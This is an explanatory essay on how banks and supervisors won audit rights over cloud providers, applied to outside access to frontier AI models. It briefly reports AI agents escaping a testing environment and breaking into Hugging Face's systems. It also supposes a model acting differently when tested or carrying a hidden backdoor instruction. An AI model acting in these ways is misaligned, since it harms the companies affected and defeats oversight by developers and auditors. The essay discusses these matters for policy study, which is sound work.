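# What bank outsourcing audit rights teach about outside access to frontier AI models

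## Background: outsourcing, bank supervision and frontier models

A bank outsources when it pays another company to do work it would otherwise do itself. Banks have outsourced call centres and back-office processing for decades, and much of what they outsource today is computing. The technology company that supplies the service is the provider, and the public authority that oversees banks is the supervisor. Over about twenty years, supervisors in many countries have worked to secure a right to inspect providers, first through the contracts that banks sign and later through legislation. Outside testers and public authorities now similarly want to examine the most capable artificial intelligence models and their makers' records.

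### A payment system in someone else's building

Take a bank that used to run its payment system on its own machines. The system received instructions, checked balances, moved money and recorded the payments. If the supervisor's examiners doubted that the backup worked, they could walk into the machine room, read the maintenance records and ask the engineers to switch to the backup while they watched.

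The bank then moves the system to a large cloud company. Its payment software now runs in a data centre that it neither owns nor manages, alongside the software of thousands of other customers, some of them rival banks. The customers share the building, the power supply, the network and often the physical servers. The provider's software divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and keeps each customer's data separate.

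The bank has sensible reasons for the move. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, lists specialised expertise, lower costs, easier scaling and better resilience among the benefits in its summary *Sound management of third-party risk* (2026). It weighs these against the loss of direct control over operations and data. In the example, the bank still decides which of its staff may log in and how its payment software works. The provider controls the doors, the hardware, the engineers with privileged access and the software that keeps customers separate. The evidence of whether those controls work consists of entry records, repair histories, backup test results and incident reports, nearly all of which are in the provider's files.

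This is awkward for the supervisor, because its powers come with the banking licence. It can demand documents from the bank, send in examiners, impose penalties and, as a last resort, withdraw the licence. It does not license the cloud company, which may have its headquarters in another country and may earn only a small part of its income from banks. Examiners who went to the bank to inspect the payment system could see the contract and the login page, but not the system itself, which runs on the cloud company's computers.

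Inspections are harder still when customers share the same systems. An inspector sent by one bank to the data centre might see other customers' information, so the provider has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, besides the burden of hosting thousands of separate visits. But a fault in the shared layer can affect all those customers at once, so they and their supervisors have more reason to inspect it.

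### Supervisor, bank and provider

Banking law ties the bank to its supervisor, and a contract ties the provider to the bank. The supervisor and the provider have no direct relationship until someone creates one.

Supervisors start from the principle that a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. The current international statement of this principle is the Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). The committee is where banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards. For banks, the 2025 principles replaced a 2005 paper that covered only outsourcing. Under them, the use of providers should not reduce a bank's responsibility to customers and supervisors or hinder effective oversight. The principles are guidance for large international banks, and it is up to national authorities to give them legal force.

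Cloud contracts complicate the principle somewhat because they commonly divide security between the two sides. Under this arrangement, known as shared responsibility, the provider secures the machines and the bank secures its own settings. The Basel Committee says that the bank's board keeps ultimate responsibility for overseeing the risks that providers bring, however the tasks are divided. A bank therefore cannot excuse poor oversight by arguing after a failure that the fault was the provider's.

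In the European Union the principle is law. Under Article 28 of the *DORA regulation* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms that use outside information and communication technology "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their legal obligations. The payment system in the example would come under DORA. Services that do not involve such technology come under separate guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which published a new version on 18 September 2026. The new guidelines had no effective date as of 1 October, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

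Responsibility does not by itself give a bank evidence about its provider. Its board can be fully answerable for a data hall that none of the bank's staff may enter. But because the supervisor can penalise the bank for poor control of its provider, the bank has good reason to insist on access before it signs. The Basel Committee includes two sets of access rights among the matters a bank should consider in its contract, one for the bank and one for its supervisors, and both extend to the provider's premises. This is the origin of the audit right, an enforceable entitlement to enter premises, see records and systems, and test controls. The supervisor's version depends on what local law and agreements between national authorities permit. The contract therefore creates the missing relationship between supervisor and provider through the bank, and the strength of that relationship depends on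 what the bank was able to negotiate.

### What an AI developer holds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as performance no more than a year behind the best. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like cloud companies, they hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and arguments about outside access often involve four kinds of it.

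Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts with numbers that encode nothing useful and gradually adjusts them as the model learns to predict text and later to carry out tasks. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has the computers to run them can use the model without the developer's help or safeguards. This makes weights unlike most things that an auditor asks to see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats wider access to weights as a risk in itself, which could have results including catastrophic misuse. The paper is discussing a company's own auditors, who would ordinarily expect to see everything.

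A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment in its training. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. An outsider with a series of checkpoints could find out when a dangerous ability first appeared, or compare the version testers saw with the version the public received. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release, which makes that comparison worthwhile.

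Training data is what the model learned from, including text, images, computer code, and examples that people or other models wrote specifically for training. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about it. At the minimal level, the developer names the topics and sources it left out and the sensitive topics it kept in. At the middle level, it also gives proportions, such as the share of the data that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. At the fullest level, outsiders also learn how the developer selected and filtered the data, and can run controlled searches of it themselves. With each level, testers learn more about which abilities to look for, but competitors also learn more about how to build the model if the details leak.

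Logs are records of what happened. Training logs show which data and settings the developer used and what went wrong. Other logs are transcripts of the model at work inside the company, where staff may use it well before the public can. Logs also include alerts from systems that monitor for suspicious behaviour. An outsider with the weights can test what a model is able to do, but finding out what it has already done on the company's network requires reading the logs.

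### How far an outsider can see into a model

Besides access to records, outsiders can have different levels of access to the model itself. The usual scale has three levels, which Charnock and colleagues define by what the tester can do. A tester might, for example, want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

A tester with black-box access sends requests to the model and reads its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but cannot see the model's internal workings. If the model declines to help, the tester has to work out whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. The developer can make this easier by turning off its safety filters or by providing a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. This is still black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's outputs.

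Grey-box access gives a tester a partial view of a model's internals. The tester might see the score the model gives every possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The tester may also be able to train the model further on their own examples, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses.

White-box access gives a tester full use of a model's internals. The tester can read and alter activations anywhere in the model, calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the result, and retrain the model towards a goal of their choosing. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the tester works through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices. Some risk remains, because a determined tester could reconstruct parts of the model from what the interface returns.

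More access generally allows better tests, but how much better depends on what the tester is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. Queries and network size mattered more than access for measuring whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. For detecting whether a language model was lying, the crucial improvement came from seeing the model's first available layer of activations as well as its outputs, while extra queries and a larger auditing network helped modestly. The study used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. Still, the result is evidence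 against demanding white-box access for every audit.

Outsiders often get little more than black-box access, and they are short of time. A European code of practice for developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

### Evaluators and regulators

Those testers were evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. They included Apollo Research, which specialises in AI safety testing, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government but was acting as an evaluator. An evaluator generally gets access because the developer has agreed to it, and can see what the agreement allows. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over developers. It can compel developers to give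 it access, within the limits set by its legislature, whether or not it has the staff to understand what it obtains.

Brundage and colleagues want a larger role for private evaluators, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise and speed. They also argue that published information is not enough, because it rarely shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They therefore propose that auditors see confidential material, including training processes and records of safety decisions, and interview staff. Several of them work for evaluators and so have a professional interest in the proposal, but their description of current practice is hard to dispute: access depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public, and developers can substantially influence an assessment's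 timing, scope and publication.

A recent incident shows how narrow such access can be. Autonomous AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the break-in did not trigger this duty because the law's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

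A bank supervisor investigating a failure at a cloud provider can hold a licensed bank to account. If that bank negotiated well, the supervisor also has a written right to enter the provider's premises and see its records. No such licensed customer stands between the public and an AI developer, so anyone investigating a developer starts from a weaker position. Which parts of the bank outsourcing rules could still secure access to frontier models?

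## What a bank's right to audit its provider contains

Supervisors and lawyers use "audit right" for four entitlements that a bank can hold separately. Access lets a visitor into the provider's buildings and onto its systems. Information on request obliges the provider to supply documents and answer questions. An audit of controls lets someone check that a safeguard works, for instance by switching off the main payment server and timing how long the backup takes to start. Inspection by the supervisor gives the public authority these powers in its own name, so it doesn't have to rely on what the bank chose to examine.

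The differences between these rights matter when a contract grants only some of them. With only a right to information, the bank in the payment example would receive the provider's own account of its backup tests. With only a right of access, its staff could tour the data centre and check the door locks. If only the bank could audit, a supervisor that distrusted the bank's findings could not check them.

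### From guidelines to binding law

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the forerunner of the European Banking Authority (EBA), wrote the first common European rules, its *Guidelines on Outsourcing* (2006). Until then, the introduction explains, each country's supervisor had taken its own approach. The guidelines set out what an outsourcing contract should contain, including one provision on the bank's access to the provider and another on the supervisor's. A draft had proposed that supervisors could interfere in the contract itself, but CEBS recorded that respondents strongly rejected the idea and some demanded its deletion.

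The guidelines left much to national authorities. In a 2015 survey of 24 national frameworks, the EBA found that 53% had adopted them in full, 38% in part and 8% not at all. The EBA's *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017) reported these figures and called for the bank and its supervisor each to have full access to the cloud provider's head offices and operations centres, including the "devices, systems, networks and data used for providing the services outsourced". Both were also to have unrestricted rights of inspection and audit related to those services. The recommendations applied from July 2018 to all cloud outsourcing, however minor. They were not binding, because the EBA had no mandate to write binding standards on the subject, but national supervisors had to comply or explain why they did not.

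In 2019 the EBA merged the cloud rules into new guidelines covering all outsourcing. These replaced both earlier texts from 30 September 2019, as Ganado Advocates' *EBA/GL/2019/02* records. Section 13.3 contained the access and audit provisions, which now also gave inspectors access to the provider's staff and external auditors. Unlike the 2017 text, the new guidelines required the full set of rights only for a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's business, soundness or legal compliance. For other functions, as the legal news service Out-Law explained, the rights could be proportionate to the risk.

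DORA, a European Union regulation that has applied since January 2025, turned the clause from a recommendation into law. Article 28 covers how a financial firm plans its audits and when it must be able to leave a provider, and Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. DORA added a right to copy certain documents on site. It also obliges the provider to take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers. But it gives an audit right only in contracts for critical or important functions. In other technology contracts, the provider need only cooperate fully with the bank's authorities. The full clause therefore applies to a narrower range of contracts than it did in 2017.

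DORA now governs cloud computing and other technology services, while the 2019 guidelines still apply to services such as cash handling or document storage. The EBA's September 2026 guidelines will replace the 2019 ones, and Morrison Foerster reports that firms will have a two-year transition for existing contracts that support critical or important functions. The new guidelines also cover most other arrangements with outside suppliers, not only outsourcing. EBA (2025) presented the revision as aligning the older rules with DORA. EBA's *Draft Consultation Paper on the Guidelines on Sound Management of Third-Party Risk* (2025) includes a section on access, information and audit rights.

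ESMA's *Guidelines On outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2025), from the EU's securities markets authority, apply only to the small group of depositaries (firms that safeguard investment funds' assets) that fall outside DORA. They're useful mainly because they describe in more detail than DORA how a cloud inspection should work.

Supervisors elsewhere use much the same contractual method. In the UK, Computer Weekly recounts, the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance called for firms and their auditors to have access to a provider's "business premises" before the EBA's recommendations took over for banks. After Brexit, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, kept the approach and said in a 2021 statement that it expected full access and unrestricted audit for material outsourcing. The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects to be able to inspect subcontractors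 as well as the main provider, and its binding notice on banks' outsourcing took effect in December 2024. Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires material contracts to give the regulator access to documents and data and the right to visit on site, and to bar the provider from impeding the regulator's work.

### Inside a critical-function clause

If the bank from the payment example drafted its cloud contract today, the contract would need everything in Article 30, because payments are a critical function.

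The bank may enter the provider's premises itself or appoint someone else to do so, such as an accounting firm. Its supervisor has a separate right to enter. The provider must also cooperate with the resolution authority, the public body that takes charge of a failing bank, and with anyone the authorities appoint. DORA's one exception allows microenterprises, which are very small firms, to agree to leave inspection to an independent third party chosen by the provider, as long as they can ask that party for information at any time. A bank of any size must keep the right to pick its own auditor.

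Under Article 30, these visitors have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", but only as part of the bank's right to monitor the provider's performance. An auditor of the payment service could therefore ask for the access records of the servers that run it, but would have no basis for demanding the provider's plans for its retail business. ESMA says explicitly that access extends only as far as is necessary to monitor the provider's performance under the contract and its compliance with the rules that apply. The right to take copies is narrower. It covers relevant documentation on site only if it is "critical to the operations" of the provider. This is an odd test, because a maintenance log might matter a great deal to one bank and very little to the cloud company as a whole.

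"Unrestricted" mainly means that the provider may not use another contract or an internal policy, such as a ban on visitors, to obstruct access. It is less clear whether the word also overrides other legislation. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, received a question from someone who thought that unrestricted access contradicted a strict national law on communications services.

DORA sets no notice period. The bank must decide in advance, based on risk, how often it will audit and which areas it will cover, and the contract must provide for details of the scope, procedure and frequency of inspections. The EBA's 2017 recommendations called for reasonable notice before a visit except in an emergency. ESMA adds an exception for cases where a warning would make the audit ineffective. This exception is important to anyone who suspects concealment, because a provider with three weeks'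 notice can tidy its access permissions before the auditor arrives.

A provider may run the payment service on a subcontractor's equipment or software. The contract must state whether the provider may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions. Before signing, the bank must also assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would weaken its own monitoring or its supervisor's. In 2025 the European Commission adopted more detailed rules that extend the rights of access, inspection and audit to subcontractors that support a critical function. Supervisors have differed over how much control the bank should have when a provider changes subcontractors. In 2017 the EBA required advance notice and a right to terminate, but not the bank's consent. ESMA now expects the bank to have a right to object or a right of prior approval.

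When a service is technically complex, Article 28 requires the bank to verify that its auditors have the right skills and knowledge, whether they are its own staff, outsiders or a pool shared with other customers. This duty falls on the bank, so the provider has no formal veto over an auditor it considers unqualified.

DORA allows the parties to agree on alternative levels of assurance when an inspection would endanger the provider's other customers. For example, scanning a shared server for weaknesses might slow another bank's payments or expose its data. In the 2017 version, the substitute had to provide a level of assurance similar to the one the bank required. ESMA says the provider must clearly explain the risk and agree on another way to reach a similar result, such as testing the specific control and including the result in a report. The exception is reasonable, but nearly every intrusive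 test in a shared data centre affects another customer, so a provider could use it to avoid most such tests if it didn't have to give reasons.

If the provider obstructs an inspection, the bank's ultimate remedy is to terminate the contract. Article 28 requires that the bank be able to do so if the provider significantly breaches the contract, or if the arrangement prevents the supervisor from effectively supervising the bank. Both grounds cover obstruction, though neither names it. The contract must also include an adequate transition period, during which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves its work elsewhere. Without that period, the bank could not credibly threaten to leave, because leaving would stop its own payments. Even with it, both sides know when they dispute an inspection that moving a payment system is expensive and risky.

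### Why cloud companies signed

Supervisors relied on their power over banks, because none of these rules bound a cloud company that refused to sign. A bank that could not obtain the required terms could not lawfully outsource the function, and the provider lost the sale.

The Netherlands used this method early. Dutch financial firms may not use a cloud provider unless the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has the right to examine it, as Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB reaches agreement with Google on right to examine* (2016) explains. In December 2011 DNB issued a circular setting requirements for firms that wanted to use the cloud. On 6 November 2012 it announced that Microsoft had accepted an audit right in its contracts with Dutch financial institutions for Office 365, its online office software. Mondaq's *Dutch financial regulator agrees with Microsoft on audit right for cloud contracts*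 describes the agreement as part of an internationally coordinated effort and notes that authorities in the United States and Australia had issued similar circulars.

Dutch law allowed DNB to monitor business operations at all times, but CIO reported that DNB had objected to contracts proposed by providers such as Microsoft because they put conditions on how often it could do so. The law firm Timelex also identified the number of visits to the provider's premises as an obstacle. Microsoft seems to have given way, since Timelex reported that DNB could now visit "at any moment" to check the data of financial firms under contract.

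Next, DNB cleared Amazon's cloud platform on 11 July 2013, which was less than a full approval of the service. Out-Law's *Amazon cloud platform meets supervision requirements, says Dutch financial services regulator* quotes Amazon as saying that firms using the platform met the requirement for supervision. These firms still had to carry out their own risk analysis and meet the other outsourcing rules. Google agreed to a standard examination clause in June 2016.

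The public evidence about these deals is incomplete. Timelex noted that the details of the Microsoft agreement were unavailable and that there seemed to be no standard clause for other firms to copy. The account of DNB's position on Amazon comes from Amazon. Still, within four years a supervisor in a medium-sized country had obtained examination rights from three of the largest American technology companies, although it licensed none of them.

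A single bank would have struggled to do the same. In the EBA's 2017 consultation, which drew 47 responses, respondents stressed that financial institutions have little bargaining power against large cloud companies, which sell standard services on standard terms. A legal requirement changes that negotiation because every bank in the country has to ask for the same thing, so the provider cannot turn to a less demanding bank. Competition among cloud companies for the banks' business also helped. Microsoft soon presented its agreement as a reason to buy. Its regional legal director, Dervish Tayyip, told Out-Law that customers could stay compliant in the cloud if they chose their vendor carefully.

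Out-Law was sceptical about suppliers having to negotiate access for every regulator, in every country, to every building where they process data. Respondents to the EBA's consultation suggested model clauses that would cover all the regulatory requirements, so that each bank would not have to negotiate them separately. DORA requires the parties only to consider any standard clauses that public authorities have developed, not to use them.

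### What the providers objected to and what they got

The EBA kept both physical access and logical access, which means the ability to examine data and settings through the system itself. Industry respondents' best argument was that logical access would reveal far more than a site visit, because a cloud company encrypts a customer's data, cuts it into pieces and spreads them across many systems, data centres and countries. An inspector who visits one building could check the locks and the visitor list but would learn little about the data. This is surely right for most questions about a payment service, but it is a better argument for adding logical access than for giving up physical access, because someone with a key to the server room can still unplug a machine or tamper with it.

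The objections about cost and other customers' privacy were easier to accommodate. The EBA let banks exercise their rights according to risk, and banks without their own audit staff could share an audit with other customers or use independent certificates. It also accepted notice periods, substitute tests where an audit would endanger another client, and changes of subcontractor without the bank's consent. These concessions all concern how a bank uses its rights, and the bank still had to secure the full rights in the contract.

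Cloud companies tried again when the EBA was drafting its 2019 guidelines. They argued that highly standardised services sold to a broad range of customers should not have to meet every regulatory requirement, and particularly wanted lighter rules on access and audit. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the EBA made no change in response.

Microsoft's contract terms show the result for one provider. If a regulator asks for information about a bank's use of the service, the bank must first answer using the service's standard features and the information Microsoft has already provided. If the regulator asks to examine or audit the service to meet its supervisory obligations, Microsoft grants it an unrestricted right to do so, including full access to all relevant business premises. The terms also apply when a Microsoft customer builds a product on its cloud and sells it to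 a financial firm. Microsoft advertises that it gives customers 180 days' notice of any new subcontractor and lets them terminate if they disapprove, which is more than the EBA had asked for in 2017.

The EBA's 2017 recommendations placed information from an inspection under the professional secrecy rules of banking law. They also said that supervisors should not sign any agreement with a provider that would prevent them from following EU law on confidentiality and the exchange of information. A provider therefore could not use a non-disclosure agreement to stop one supervisor from lawfully sharing inspection findings with another.

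### A bank that runs on a frontier model

Now suppose the bank adds a frontier model to its payment system. Simple rules flag suspicious payments, and the model reads each flagged payment and decides whether to hold or release it. The bank buys the model through a cloud company's platform and has no contract with the developer. If the model failed, the bank would either release fraudulent payments or freeze thousands of legitimate ones, so the model is a technology service supporting a critical function, and Article 30 applies in full.

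The clause clearly applies to the cloud company, which signed it. Auditors could examine who has privileged access to the servers, how the platform separates this bank's requests from other customers', what happened during past outages and whether the backup works. They could also ask for logs of the bank's own requests and a record of which model version answered them. The bank's instructions to the model and its records of held payments are even easier to obtain, since the supervisor can demand them from the bank under ordinary banking law.

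Whether the clause covers the developer depends on how the platform works. If the platform sends each payment to the developer's own computers, the developer is performing part of the service and looks like a subcontractor, so the bank needs access and audit rights against it too. If the developer has delivered a copy of the weights and the cloud company runs the model itself, the developer looks more like a software supplier. It may never see a payment or know that the bank exists. The bank then has a right to inspect the cloud company's servers, where the weights are stored, but that right probably doesn't extend to the developer.

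What auditors may ask about the model also depends on how the contract defines the service. DORA requires precise performance targets for critical functions. If the only targets are that the model is available 99.9% of the time and replies within two seconds, an auditor monitoring performance has little reason to ask about the quality of its answers. A target for the share of frauds the model must catch in an agreed test set would let the auditor ask how the provider measured that share and whether it retested after the last update. The provider would also have to notify the bank of developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the target, which could include replacing the model.

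The clause arguably covers model weights. They are data, and the service uses them to produce every answer, so they fit the EBA's 2017 phrase about data used for providing the service. DORA did not repeat that phrase, but its right to "unrestricted" access and inspection is hardly narrower. On this reading, auditors could check how the provider stores the weights, whether it encrypts them, and who has opened or copied them. They could also compare a digital fingerprint of the file in use with that of the version the bank tested, to see whether anyone had altered it.

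The argument is much weaker if the auditors want to take a copy of the weights. DORA's copying right covers documentation, and it is a stretch to call a file of billions of numbers documentation. The bank also doesn't need its own copy to check whether the service works. The provider could insist on an alternative form of assurance, because the same weights may serve every customer of the model and a leak would harm them all. Supervisors would be unlikely to contest this.

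It is less clear whether the audit right covers white-box testing on the provider's own machines. The provider would say that the bank can measure fraud detection without seeing inside the model, by running old payments through it and counting the mistakes. That method answers most questions about performance. It is less convincing if the supervisor suspects that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or that someone has planted a hidden instruction to release payments to a certain account, because ordinary test payments might never trigger the fault. The supervisor could then argue that examining the model's internals is the only effective audit. Article 30 does not rule this out, but it also does not oblige the provider to build the tools for such an examination.

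A bank's audit right mostly does not cover training data. The developer may have finished with the data a year before the bank signed, and the service does not need it to answer a request. A general wish to know what the model learned from has little to do with monitoring a fraud service. There is a useful exception when the contract forbids using the bank's payment records to train future models. An auditor would then be entitled to check compliance, which could mean tracing where the records went or having someone search later training data for them. If only the developer can run the search, the bank needs a matching promise and audit right that bind the developer. Even then, the bank would learn very little about the training data beyond whether it included the bank's own records.

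The bank's audit right is even less likely to cover the developer's other safety records. Its tests of whether models help with weapons, its logs of how staff use unreleased models and its reports of near misses may matter greatly to the public, but they have no obvious connection with this bank's payments. If an incident disrupted the service, an auditor might see one of these records, but only the part that explains the disruption.

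Under the EBA's 2017 recommendations, a supervisor that found deficiencies was to address them by imposing measures on the bank. A contractual audit right still does not by itself let the supervisor order a developer to fix a serious flaw that an inspection finds in its model. Unless the supervisor has separate statutory powers over the developer, it can make the bank stop using the model in its fraud checks, but the developer can keep selling the same model to other customers.

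## Pooled audits and reliance on certificates

An audit right is easy to write into a contract but expensive to use. If the bank in the payment example audited its cloud company on its own, it would need auditors who understand how one server can safely hold several customers' data, and it might need them for months. The cloud company would have to take engineers off other work to answer the auditors' questions. It would then have to do the same for the next bank, whose auditors would mostly ask about the same buildings, machines and staff.

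Customers can avoid the repetition through a pooled audit, in which several of them organise a single audit of their shared provider and either do the work themselves or appoint someone to do it. A bank can also use evidence that the provider has already obtained, which Pinsent Masons' *Audit rights in outsourcing* divides into certificates and audit reports. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that an organisation's policies, systems or controls meet a particular standard. An audit report sets out the findings of an outside firm or the provider's own internal audit department. The provider commissions both, so it chooses the auditor and largely decides which services and controls to examine, whereas the customers make most of those choices in a pooled audit.

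These alternatives were among the EBA's concessions in 2017. One interviewee told Computer Weekly that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not accept unrestricted audit access to virtually everything they did, but had accepted the EBA's terms. Only banks could use the alternatives. RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits* (2017) pointed out that supervisors could not join a pooled audit in place of having their own access.

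### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attest

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them, check that the controls work and fix what doesn't. A certification body audits the organisation against the standard and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years with a lighter check each year. The certificate attests that a working management system exists within a stated scope, but it does not show which samples the auditor took or how any particular control performed. Two certified companies can have rather different controls, because the standard lets each choose those that suit its own risks.

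A certificate's scope needs careful reading. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had its ISO certificates reissued on 31 May 2026 after the auditor EY CertifyPoint reported no findings, according to *2026 ISO and CSA STAR certificates are now available*, Note's repost of the company's notice. The new certificates covered two more services than before, so a bank using either service a month earlier would have been relying on a certificate that didn't include it.

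SOC 2 reports come from the American accounting profession and contain more detail. An independent accounting firm examines a provider's controls against security criteria. The provider can add criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report gives the firm's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests and results. A bank might read that the firm checked 25 former employees and found that one had kept server access a week too long.

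Even a good Type 2 report has gaps. If the provider left out the availability criteria, the report will be little help to a bank worried about backups. The report may also exclude the provider's subcontractors. Its conclusions depend on customers carrying out certain controls themselves, such as removing their own former employees' accounts, and the auditor does not check that they do.

More fundamentally, neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 starts from what a particular customer needs. A bank that must restart payments within ten minutes of a failure needs to know how quickly the provider's system restarts, and evidence of yearly backup tests doesn't show that. If the bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud, neither document would normally show how many frauds the model catches. More specialised catalogues of controls are appearing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Cloud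 Service Providers (CSP)* extends this kind of checking to AI services, but tells auditors to use professional judgement because the technology and the rules are changing so quickly.

### When a bank may rely on the provider's evidence

The conditions are now binding EU law for technology services that support a critical or important function, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which fills in the details of DORA. The regulation requires a bank to use its own internal auditors or a third party it appoints, and lets it use pooled audits, certificates and the provider's reports "where appropriate". The European Commission revised the draft to make it clearer that the bank's own or appointed auditors come first.

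Before relying on a certificate or report, the bank must be satisfied with the provider's audit plan and ensure that the document covers the systems and key controls the bank has identified. In the payment example, the bank would list what the service depends on, such as the main and backup servers, the administrators' accounts and the software that separates customers. It would look for each item in the report and find other evidence for any that were missing. The bank must also ensure that future versions cover the key items, since a provider could drop one.

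A bank that relies on certificates or audit reports must keep assessing their contents and check that they are not obsolete. A report on the year to September is poor evidence about a data centre that opened in November. The bank must also be satisfied that the auditor is competent. Pinsent Masons notes that, under the EBA's 2019 guidelines, this means considering whether the provider changes auditors from time to time and whether someone has repeated or verified the work in the audit file. The auditor must follow widely recognised standards and test whether the key controls work in practice. A SOC 2 Type 1 report does not meet this last requirement on its own, and a bank that receives an ISO certificate without the underlying results will find it hard to know what the auditor tested.

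The last two conditions concern the contract. The bank must have a right to request changes to the scope of the certificate or report, as often as is reasonable given the risk. According to Pinsent Masons, suppliers often resist this, because a standard report saves them less work if many customers can each ask for additions. The regulation does not oblige the provider to make the changes a bank requests.

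The bank must also keep the right to carry out individual and pooled audits at its discretion. Pinsent Masons calls the similar requirement in the EBA's guidelines problematic, because a bank usually wants to rely on certificates when the supplier has resisted an individual audit. The firm reports that, in practice, banks and suppliers have negotiated a list of circumstances that trigger the individual right. A short list of triggers is hard to reconcile with an audit at the bank's discretion, although the 2024 regulation lets the parties agree on how often to hold audits.

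Even a bank that meets every condition is not allowed to rely solely on certificates and provider reports "over time". The regulation doesn't specify a period. A bank could probably start using a service based on good reports, but it would struggle to justify five years without any other audit. This limit doesn't apply to pooled audits.

The limit makes sense for critical functions. Someone reading a report can't ask to see the next log entry when an answer looks odd, or have an engineer repeat a test. The provider selected and paid the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. If every customer relies on the same report, they will all miss whatever its author missed. A bank may reasonably accept these weaknesses for its staff canteen's booking system, but a hidden fault in the payment system could stop thousands of people from paying their rent.

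### The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group

European financial firms began the best-documented pool, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), in June 2017. Girg and Bahnemann (2018) described how it was meant to work in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*. Both worked at Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange and was one of the firms involved. The group tested the method on AWS in the second half of 2017, then chose Microsoft Azure for its first full audit in 2018. It had 39 members when it audited Google Cloud in 2020, as Urbas (2021) reported for Google in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*, and more than 50 by its fifth annual audit of AWS in 2023, according to AWS.

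A firm can join a pooled audit only if it is already a customer of the provider and has an unrestricted audit right in its own contract. The pool itself has no audit right, so members use their own rights at the same time. The provider first confirms that each participant has the right, then waives confidentiality terms so that participants can discuss what they learn. This gives the provider some leverage, because without the waiver each bank could still audit but could not share its findings with the others.

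The participating firms carry out the audit themselves. The group does not hire an accounting firm for them, although a member can bring in outside auditors to work under its direction. In the pilot, some firms helped with the design and left the fieldwork to others, but for the Azure audit each firm had to supply at least one auditor and a legal contact. Each firm pays for its own staff and travel.

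The group and the provider agree on the dates and a very broad scope. The group then decides which risks are most severe, writes the detailed plan and sends the provider its first request for documents. For the 2023 audit of AWS, the auditors worked from the Cloud Security Alliance's general catalogue of cloud controls. They selected areas such as access management, encryption and activity logging, and applied them to specific services in specific locations, including the virtual servers AWS rents out in Frankfurt.

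During fieldwork the auditors read policies, examine samples of evidence and interview the provider's specialists. The 2020 audit was entirely remote because of the pandemic. Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, said in Google's account that the team also got a view of live systems. In 2023 the auditors worked partly by video and partly at Amazon's second headquarters in Virginia, which is better suited to interviewing managers than to inspecting equipment such as backup generators. The 2024 fieldwork was entirely on site, at one location in Europe and one in North America, but AWS does not say whether either was a data centre.

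These audits are slow. The 2018 timetable allowed about five or six months from the first workshop to the report. The audit of Google took about six months, and the 2024 audit of AWS ran from February to December, so some of the evidence may be quite old when the banks receive the final report.

The group first writes a report of factual observations and checks them with the provider. All participants can see the audit plans, the evidence and the reports, and each decides what the observations mean for its own business. A slow process for removing former employees' access might be tolerable for a bank that keeps only marketing material in the cloud, but not for one that runs payments there. Participants can press the provider to fix problems, separately or together. Members who didn't take part in an audit can discuss methods with the others, but they don't receive its results.

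German insurers have organised their pool differently. Thirty-six of them, with over 63% of the German market by premiums, recently completed a second joint audit of AWS through their trade association, the GDV. AWS says they hired one outside firm, DCSO, to do the whole audit remotely. Representatives of two insurers sat in on the interviews for the first time. This arrangement suits firms that cannot spare a cloud auditor for several months, but most of them examine the provider only through DCSO.

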